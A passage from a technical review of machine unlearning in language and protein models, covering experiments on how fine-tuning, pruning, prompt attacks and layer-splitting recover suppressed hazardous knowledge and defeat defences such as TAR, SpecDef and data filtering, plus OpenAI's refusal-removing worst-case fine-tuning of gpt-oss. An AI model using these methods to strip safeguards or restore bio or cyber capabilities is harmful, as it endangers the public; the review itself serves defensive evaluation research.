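A developer who unlearns a model before its first release and keeps the original private faces fewer kinds of attack. People who download the unlearned model can still compare its answer probabilities, prune it, quantize it and estimate a direction from it. Pruning alone restored about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, so keeping the original private would not have protected that checkpoint. Łucki and colleagues also note that an attacker can make a substitute for the original by fine-tuning the unlearned model until the suppressed knowledge returns.

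Unlearning helps a developer much less if they have already published the original model, because people who downloaded it don't have to switch to an unlearned version.

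## Holders of open weights who retrain the model

Someone who has downloaded an unlearned model can train it as a fine-tuning customer would, but with far more control. They can choose the loss function and exact learning rate as well as the training text, save a copy after every step, and keep the best one. They can also combine training with edits, as Hu and colleagues did when they reset the layer that RMU had corrupted.

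Retraining is usually the strongest attack on an unlearned model, but its results are hard to interpret because it can also reteach the model the forgotten facts. The relearning test in *BLADE* has this problem, since it fine-tunes the model on the TOFU questions the model had to forget.

### Testing on facts the attacker never trains on

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate old knowledge from new. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and the training text gave that year. The trained model's weights would be slightly different. If unlearning really removes the fact, the unlearned weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

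$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning procedure, *Y* is the right answer, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

No one can calculate this for a model with billions of parameters, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect unrelated facts, make the model unlearn all of them, and split them into two groups, T and V. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, trains the model on T, and tests it on V.

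For example, T might include the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975), and V the year Pac-Man came out (1980). Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone work out the second. If the model gives the right year for Pac-Man after training on T, the date must still have been in its weights. Training on T can bring it out because the same unlearning suppressed both groups, so reversing the suppression for T may also reverse it for V.

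They used four datasets of 785 multiple-choice questions each, with 628 in T and 157 in V:

- Years, which asks for the dates of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU, with its subjects sorted into broad fields that have little in common, and whole fields assigned to T or V
- WMDP-Deduped, a version of WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that test a shared skill
- Random Birthdays, which pairs invented names with random birth years that the researchers first had to teach the model

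Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. On the first three datasets, whose facts the model had learned in its original training, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Accuracy on V was still high after retraining even when they applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%.

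The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it isn't directly comparable with a recovery fraction. If the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 30% before retraining, a ratio of 88% means the unlearned model reaches 61.6% after retraining, which is a recovery fraction of about 0.79. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge and was guessing among four options would still have a ratio of 25/70, or 36%.

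The reported scores also slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates over six passes through the data and used the best result on V. An attacker who doesn't know V can't choose the best result that way, though they could set aside part of T and choose by the results on that. They also need some of the forgotten facts to put in T. For a scientific subject they can get these from textbooks, but someone looking for one private person's details may have none.

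### The birthdays that did not come back

Retraining recovered little on Random Birthdays, except after unlearning with RMU, where the ratio stayed high. After unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers, the ratio was below 35%, not much more than guessing would give.

The first version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they corrected the data, the recovery mostly disappeared. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a LessWrong post, concludes that unlearning seems to have removed these facts from the weights. He warns that tests such as TOFU, which use facts added by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look better than it is, though he bases this on a single dataset.

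A commenter on the post offered another explanation. Random birthdays have nothing in common, so the model may memorise each one separately, in which case training on some would not restore the others. Roger replied that exact dates of historical events are nearly as isolated, yet retraining restored them.

Another experiment in the paper is stronger evidence against the commenter's explanation. Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn them by training only the second half. The first half had not changed, so the birthdays must still have been in the model. They also made it keep other people's birthdays, so that it couldn't just stop answering birthday questions. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Training on some random birthdays can therefore bring back others,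 at least when the knowledge is intact and a separate part of the model suppresses it.

Unlearning doesn't always erase facts learned through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues recovered book titles from TOFU by retraining, and Yoon and colleagues recovered author names from TOFU. How well unlearning works on such facts seems to depend on the method and how long it runs.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

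*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest comparison of prompting and retraining. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology material as the forget set, and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. With a public TAR model added, they had 65 models in total.

The study tested every model against eleven attacks. Five were prompt attacks: three automated searches for a string of tokens, a version of PAIR, and a handwritten introduction claiming that experts had checked the answers. The other six were "model tampering" attacks: two altered the model's activations as it processed a question, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model. Each attack had to find a single prompt or change that worked for all the questions, which makes it harder for the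 attack itself to supply individual answers.

The table covers six of the eight methods, each at the checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Representation rerouting trains the model so that its hidden states on the forbidden topic are at right angles to the original ones. RepNoise pushes those hidden states towards random noise. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

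| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction, prompt | Recovery fraction, tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.18 | 0.70 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.30 | 1.02 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.91 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.02 | 0.88 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.04 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
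| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

For RMU, the recovery fraction is (34 − 26)/(70 − 26), or 0.18, under prompting and 31/44, or 0.70, under tampering. For ELM, it is 14/46, or 0.30, under prompting and 47/46, or 1.02, under tampering, which is a complete recovery. The attacks also raised the original model's score slightly, to 75% with prompts and 71% with tampering, so a few points of any gain may be unrelated to unlearning.

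ELM and representation rerouting had the best overall scores before the attacks, because they lowered WMDP accuracy nearly to chance with little loss elsewhere. Prompt attacks raised the WMDP accuracy of the representation rerouting model by only two points, but tampering raised it to 66%.

Che and colleagues conclude that 16 or fewer training steps can undo the best unlearning methods. Their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the highest scores in their table may have taken more than 16. Even a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

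The study also tested whether tampering could help developers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the WMDP score at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack whose details it kept from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

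Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models would be weak against prompts. Prompt attacks tended to do best on the models most vulnerable to pruning, to changes in their hidden states, or to fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. When Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under prompting from four other attacks, including tampering attacks among the possible predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, and the 65 models have limited variety because they all derive from one original and most are successive checkpoints from the same eight runs.

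A provider that never releases its weights can still use fine-tuning as a conservative test of unlearning. If fine-tuning doesn't recover the unlearned knowledge, prompting probably won't either. Resistance to prompting doesn't show that a model will resist fine-tuning, because fine-tuning recovered the knowledge from several models where prompting had recovered almost none.

### Whether retraining teaches the answers

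Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery experiments put new information into the model and then count it as old knowledge. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of those questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its training data included none of these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

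Feng and colleagues attribute the rise in multiple-choice accuracy after fine-tuning on TOFU to accidental patterns in the dataset that let a model pick the right option without knowing the author. Overlap between the training and test sets may also have contributed. Each author has ten questions, and the sets overlap unless all ten are in the same one. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model remembered anything.

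*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small-scale experiment that separates teaching a model a secret from recovering one it still contains. The researchers edited a model so that it stopped producing a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret itself. The secret came back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited, so this training was too easy to be a useful test. When they instead trained the model on related text that never mentioned the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. This second test missed knowledge that was still there, because a probe could detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's hidden states.

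Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to optimised prompts. The enhanced GCG attack that Łucki and colleagues used finds a 100-token prefix from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Such a prefix can carry roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Answering 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could encode the answers.

The prefix may not contain the answers, even though it has room for them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and the search had no direct access to the answers to the rest. In a further test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology questions, then used seven of those questions to find a prefix for the fine-tuned model. The same prefix raised the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that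 prompts can inject knowledge. But the prefix may equally have helped the model use what it already knew, since it is hard to see how seven questions could supply hundreds of other answers.

The split between T and V answers the objection about new information fairly well. Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a Llama that had never been trained on the random birthdays, and the attack's best score was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25%, and with only 157 questions in V, the best of several dozen attempts could reach 31% by luck. No such control exists for historical dates, because any useful language model has been trained on text about them.

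A later defence provides a partial substitute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of split on Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning with RMU, retraining on T raised accuracy on the dates in V from 33.0% to 64.3%. After unlearning with the paper's own method, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.9%. If training on T taught the model the other dates, or a trick for picking the right option, both models should have improved. The hardened model remained capable, scoring almost as high as the original on MMLU. The comparison is imperfect because a method that resists retraining might also make a model slower to learn such tricks.

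Some other results are hard to explain by injection. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on either the biology or the cybersecurity part of WMDP also restored knowledge in the other, which the training data couldn't have taught. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a result from Łucki and colleagues, who trained an RMU model on five samples from the retain set. Its biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning, a recovery fraction of 0.94. The five samples were harmless text on other subjects, so they couldn't have supplied the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

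The split doesn't address another of Feng and colleagues' objections, that the result depends on how researchers ask the question. Retraining restored accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, particularly after NPO. Retraining also needed fewer examples when the examples matched the format of the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for everything else, so their 88% shows that the model could pick the right option again, not that it could explain the subject.

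Feng and colleagues propose that researchers measure how much information an attack adds and set a limit, an "injection budget", in advance, but they admit that nobody has a good way to measure it. A control model that never had the knowledge is simpler to use where one exists. Yoon and colleagues used one for TOFU, and *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) used one for image classifiers. In the latter study, the model trained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% accuracy under an attack that restored the unlearned models' accuracy.

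### Defences built to resist retraining

An attacker who only wants a capable model doesn't care whether retraining recovers the removed knowledge or teaches it again. Some developers have therefore tried to make the retraining itself fail. Their defences have mostly seemed effective until someone changed the attack.

TAR had by far the lowest recovery fraction in Che and colleagues' study, at 0.19. But its models scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench and struggled to write fluently, so nobody would want to use them. Gradient difference damaged the model just as badly, and attacks still recovered nearly all the knowledge, so poor fluency doesn't by itself protect it. TAR also prepares a model only for the kinds of training it simulates. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's developers had shown it to be vulnerable to LoRA, which many people use to fine-tune open models.

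RepNoise did not withstand a wider search of fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger took a model from RepNoise's developers and split the forgotten material into two sets, T and V. They fine-tuned the model on T with many learning rates and training lengths, then tested it on V. The best combinations raised accuracy on V to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model, before RepNoise was applied.

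Whether a defence seems to work can depend on the learning rate alone. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B until the models scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the average number of steps this took at four learning rates.

| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
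|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Only 55.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | Only 30.7% after 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR seems to succeed at the lowest learning rate, where its score had hardly moved after 510 steps. The score passed 60% in 126 steps when the rate was five times higher. An attacker can quickly try all four rates, but a developer who tests only the lowest may release the model with false confidence.

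These numbers measure the attacker's effort, not how much lost knowledge was recovered. The model with no unlearning started at only 48.2%, so the training improved even a model that had lost nothing. A model whose developers had filtered the topic out of its training data also passed 60%, after 126 steps at the highest rate. Some of the gain must come from new knowledge or practice with the format.

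### Making the training diverge

Rosati and colleagues explain why defences of this kind can slow an attacker and why they can't stop one. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, and the size of a safe step depends on how sharply the loss curves. Take a single weight *x* with loss ½*Lx*², where *L* is the curvature. One step with learning rate η changes the weight to

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta L)\,x$$

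The weight *x* shrinks towards its best value, zero, only if the learning rate η times *L* is less than 2. With *L* = 1,000 and η = 0.001, it reaches zero in one step. If a defender raises *L* to a million, the same learning rate multiplies *x* by −999 at every step, and training diverges. The attacker would have to use a learning rate below 0.000002, and many language models learn almost nothing at rates under 0.000001.

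The SpecDef defence raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. A layer's singular values are the amounts by which its weights stretch the input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a big number and inserts another layer beside each of those layers to shrink the result back. With a multiplier of 10,000 on a model unlearned with ELM, training failed at all five learning rates tested, usually within about ten steps. The model's MMLU score barely changed.

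But someone who understands SpecDef can easily undo it by merging each stretched layer with the one that compensates for it. More generally, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from *M* to *M*^(1/k) by splitting each layer into *k* layers. When one layer had a multiplier of a billion, adding three layers reduced it to its fourth root, about 178, and the model passed 60% again after 30 steps.

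When the researchers protected every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the defence made the model four to ten times larger, depending on the multiplier. At the top of that range, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The slowdown and added size might deter a hobbyist but not a government. The proof covers any defence that relies on large singular values to slow training, and under standard assumptions Rosati and colleagues find no other way to raise the curvature without limit.

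They recommend such methods for preventing accidents, such as a company unintentionally undoing unlearning. Even for this use, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it blocks training on every subject and many people download open models specifically to fine-tune them.

### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues try to change what unlearning does to the model so that ordinary retraining no longer reverses it. They measured how hidden activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary across the forget set and found that a few directions, which they call the dominant components, account for most of the variation. They call the many other directions the minor components. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

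Their theory gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining undoes along one direction:

$$\text{share undone} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T_r}$$

where σ² is the variation along that direction, *T*ᵣ is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variation of a minor one. By the time retraining has undone 99% of the change along the dominant direction, it has undone only about 4.5% along the minor one.

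Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the average activation and the dominant directions before it calculates the unlearning loss, so that training acts on what is left. It can be added to existing methods. The best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which drives the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, and CIR, an earlier technique that filters shared patterns out of each training update. The table gives accuracy on V before and after retraining on T, with recovery fractions in brackets.

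| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% (0.90) | 26.7% → 49.8% (0.62) | 33.0% → 64.3% (0.88) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% (0.45) | 22.1% → 29.7% (0.18) | 32.7% → 39.4% (0.19) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% (0.18) | 22.8% → 26.4% (0.09) | 25.9% → 30.9% (0.12) |

Unlike TAR, the full combination leaves the model usable. Its MMLU scores were between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model, while RMU's fell as low as 45.5%. The full combination's results are the best so far on the kind of test that Deeb and Roger introduced.

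Much of the resistance to retraining comes from CIR. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU without CIR, retraining still raised cybersecurity accuracy to 53.9%. The recovery fractions also exaggerate MCU's contribution on that dataset. Without MCU, the model started at 20.2%, below chance, so almost five points of its gain only returned it to chance. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and accuracy was still lower with MCU (31.6%) than without it (37.2%).

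Low recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack could miss facts that a model hides one by one in different places, because relearning T would then not help recover V. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as holding details specific to individual examples. Unlearning in those components might erase the details, or it might hide them separately, in a way the attack can't detect. The experiment with birthdays in separate layers is mildly reassuring, since retraining worked on a model that had to hide some people's birthdays and keep others. However, the hiding in that experiment wasn't designed to resist retraining.

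The formula also describes slow recovery along the minor directions, and defences that depend on slowness have done badly once attackers adapted. Xiao and colleagues argue that more training steps wouldn't help in their case, because details specific to one example tend to cancel out when the attacker trains on other examples. That argument assumes the attacker trains in the ordinary way. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantization for future work, and quantization would be an important test. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers' resistance to relearning depended on how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values.

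## Open weights when the knowledge was never learned

Even if an unlearning method left no trace of the forgotten facts, someone who downloaded the model could teach it those facts again from papers and textbooks. Perfect removal would only make this as hard as teaching the facts to a model that never learned them.

The relearning floor is the effort needed to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, including computing time, suitable training text and the skill to run the training. If an unlearned model takes much less effort than this to restore, the attacker has had a head start, most likely from knowledge still in the weights. The recovery fraction doesn't reveal the head start, because anyone who trains for long enough can bring it to 1. Suppose a model that was never trained on a subject needs 2,000 training steps to reach 60% on a test, and an unlearned model needs 40. Both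 reach the same score, but the unlearned model needs only a fiftieth as many steps.

The floor matters mainly for hazardous knowledge. Someone who could teach a model a stranger's home address already knows the address, so perfect removal would be enough for an erasure request.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, directly measured the floor, here the effort it takes to teach Korean to a model trained only on English, in a small experiment. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models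 on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

To check whether a model has reached the floor, an evaluator therefore has to retrain it alongside one that never had the knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

The surest way to reach the floor is to leave the material out of the training data, which amounts to exact unlearning done in advance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took this approach for the biology that WMDP covers.

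The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. This stage flagged 8.4% of the main training documents, and the rest needed no further check. A small classifier then decides which of the flagged documents to discard. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document.

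O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. Before testing knowledge of the filtered subject, the researchers had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

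The 46% figure casts some doubt on other WMDP results. If unlearning lowered a model's score from 65% to 25%, an attack that only taught it to prefer long answers could raise the score to 46%, a recovery fraction of 0.53.

The main attack trained the filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set, the same documents used to build the blocklist. Training made two passes through the documents, totalling 305 million tokens over roughly 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier defences added after training had failed within a few hundred steps.

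Training the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting, but didn't change the filtered models' scores, presumably because these models had no suppressed knowledge to bring back.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Someone with the computers, code and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. A later paper on protein models, discussed below, estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing time.

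O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be the most expensive part of an attack. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble than a benchmark's stand-in for it. This expense would protect a model well against the first attacker but less well against later ones, who could reuse the first dataset if it leaked. It also wouldn't stop attackers from teaching the model subjects that ordinary textbooks cover. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

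Filtering may not withstand 10,000 steps of other attacks either. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, a model with filtered training data scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions after 126 steps. The two teams may have used different training text and questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a developer shouldn't quote the 10,000-step figure as a general property of filtering.

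### Making a model harder to teach

A model can in principle be made harder to teach than one that simply lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by adding biology documents to the training data that a language model had rewritten to be false. At best, the filtered models then learned the true facts slightly more slowly. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised their WMDP scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at picking the likely option.

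Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success using it during the original training. They ranked web documents by how medical they were, removed the most medical ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. They suggest that this works because ordinary training keeps supporting the model's other abilities while gradient ascent pushes against the medical ones.

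Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, a set-up they took from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering became more effective as models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi attacked each model by training it on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such text as well as a model with no filtering. The table shows the number of tokens this took, in millions.

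| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

DETER required 20.36 times as many tokens as document filtering alone at about a billion parameters, but only 3.05 times as many at the smallest size. RMU, applied after training, added little at any size. DETER barely changed the largest model's loss on general text, though it did more damage to performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

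These budgets are small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, so the amount of text the attacker needs has grown from one novel to about twenty. They trained only one model of each kind at each size, which is a weak basis for predicting how the method would work on a model a hundred times larger.

Multiplying the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* by 20 would also be a mistake, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of journal articles. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, which requires particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack and used medical questions instead, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering, but token filtering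 had caught up with it by the end.

A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows why a score taken before an attack is a poor guide to the score after it. An optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for gradient ascent. When the two shared their averages, the model scored far worse on medicine before the attack, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the attack's first few steps. Sharing also ruined the model's performance on biology.

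### Protein models

Filtering was less durable in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations. A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Once trained, it can also estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

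Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. One family of viruses accounted for about 78% of what the largest model lost at predicting viral sequences, so the average overstates the effect on the other families.

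Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, the three-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

The computation needed to recover the ability to predict viral sequences rose with model size. It was 9 to 16 times as much at 650 million parameters as at 150 million, and another 3 to 6 times as much at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think this requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the trend is too uneven to say how large they would have to be.

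This attack and the one in *Deep Ignorance* used similar amounts of computation, although the two results sound like opposites. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is a billion billion operations). Restoring the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. One team called filtering tamper-resistant and the other called it not durable, partly because the first compared filtering with weaker defences and the second with what an attacker can afford. Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost performance in *Deep Ignorance*, a less favourable reading than the original paper's.

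There are still good reasons why language models may behave differently:

- Most viral sequences are in public databases with labels, so an attacker can assemble the training data almost for free. Maiwald and colleagues leave this cost out and warn that it may be much higher for other kinds of model.
- The attack on the protein models practises the skill that the main test measures, which is predicting hidden amino acids. The attack on the language models used scientific papers, and the test used questions about them.
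- The protein models learned little about the missing virus families from the families that remained. A language model that reasons well might work out some of what its developers removed.

The first two would make filtering more robust in language models, and the third would make it less robust. Maiwald and colleagues also tested only one type of protein model, which performs relatively poorly on viral proteins even without filtering.

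Other work on biological models supports their caution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored knowledge excluded from training in some cases. Lack of skill may not stop attackers for long, since GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models.

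### Distilling a model that already has the knowledge

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already learned the material. The developer could retrain it on filtered data, but would have to check every training document and repeat the whole training run. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper method, based on the third model in their Korean experiment.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Companies often use it to make smaller copies of large models that cost less to run. Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge, then distil the resulting model into a student that starts from random weights. The student doesn't acquire the suppressed knowledge because it learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show it. In some of their tests, students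 relearned the forgotten material almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

Unlearning has to suppress the knowledge in the teacher's outputs, or the student will learn it from them. In one test, models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left 6.8% and 62% respectively, and distillation did less to protect the RMU model's student from relearning.

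Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. To save some of this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight becomes

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. Take a weight of 0.5, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. At α = 0 the model is untouched, and at α = 1 nothing of it remains. The damaged model then learns to copy the outputs of the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of the performance on retained material, or has been through the training data once.

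More damage slows relearning, but repair then requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which may be the bigger saving for a developer with billions of documents.

These figures come from small models and artificial subjects. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 4.9% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because their budget limited distillation to an amount of text equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A large developer could afford a longer repair, and if it already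 plans to distil a model into a smaller one, unlearning the larger model first adds little cost.

### Testing a model before release

A developer that releases weights can't promise that nobody will teach the model a forbidden subject. But it can estimate how capable an attacker could make the model, and whether the attacker could get the same help from a model already public. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight language model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger of the model's two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

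The simulated attacker is a well-funded technical team that can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It can collect specialist training data, run large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task), and spend at least a million dollars on computing time, more than ten thousand times what it cost to restore the largest protein model.

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% without harming its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and gave it a terminal and a browser.

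They compared the results with OpenAI's own o3 and with three open models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below "High" capability, the level at which it expects a model to make severe harm significantly easier. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Training barely improved its performance on cybersecurity tests, where it stayed below o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but wouldn't substantially advance it.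 This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

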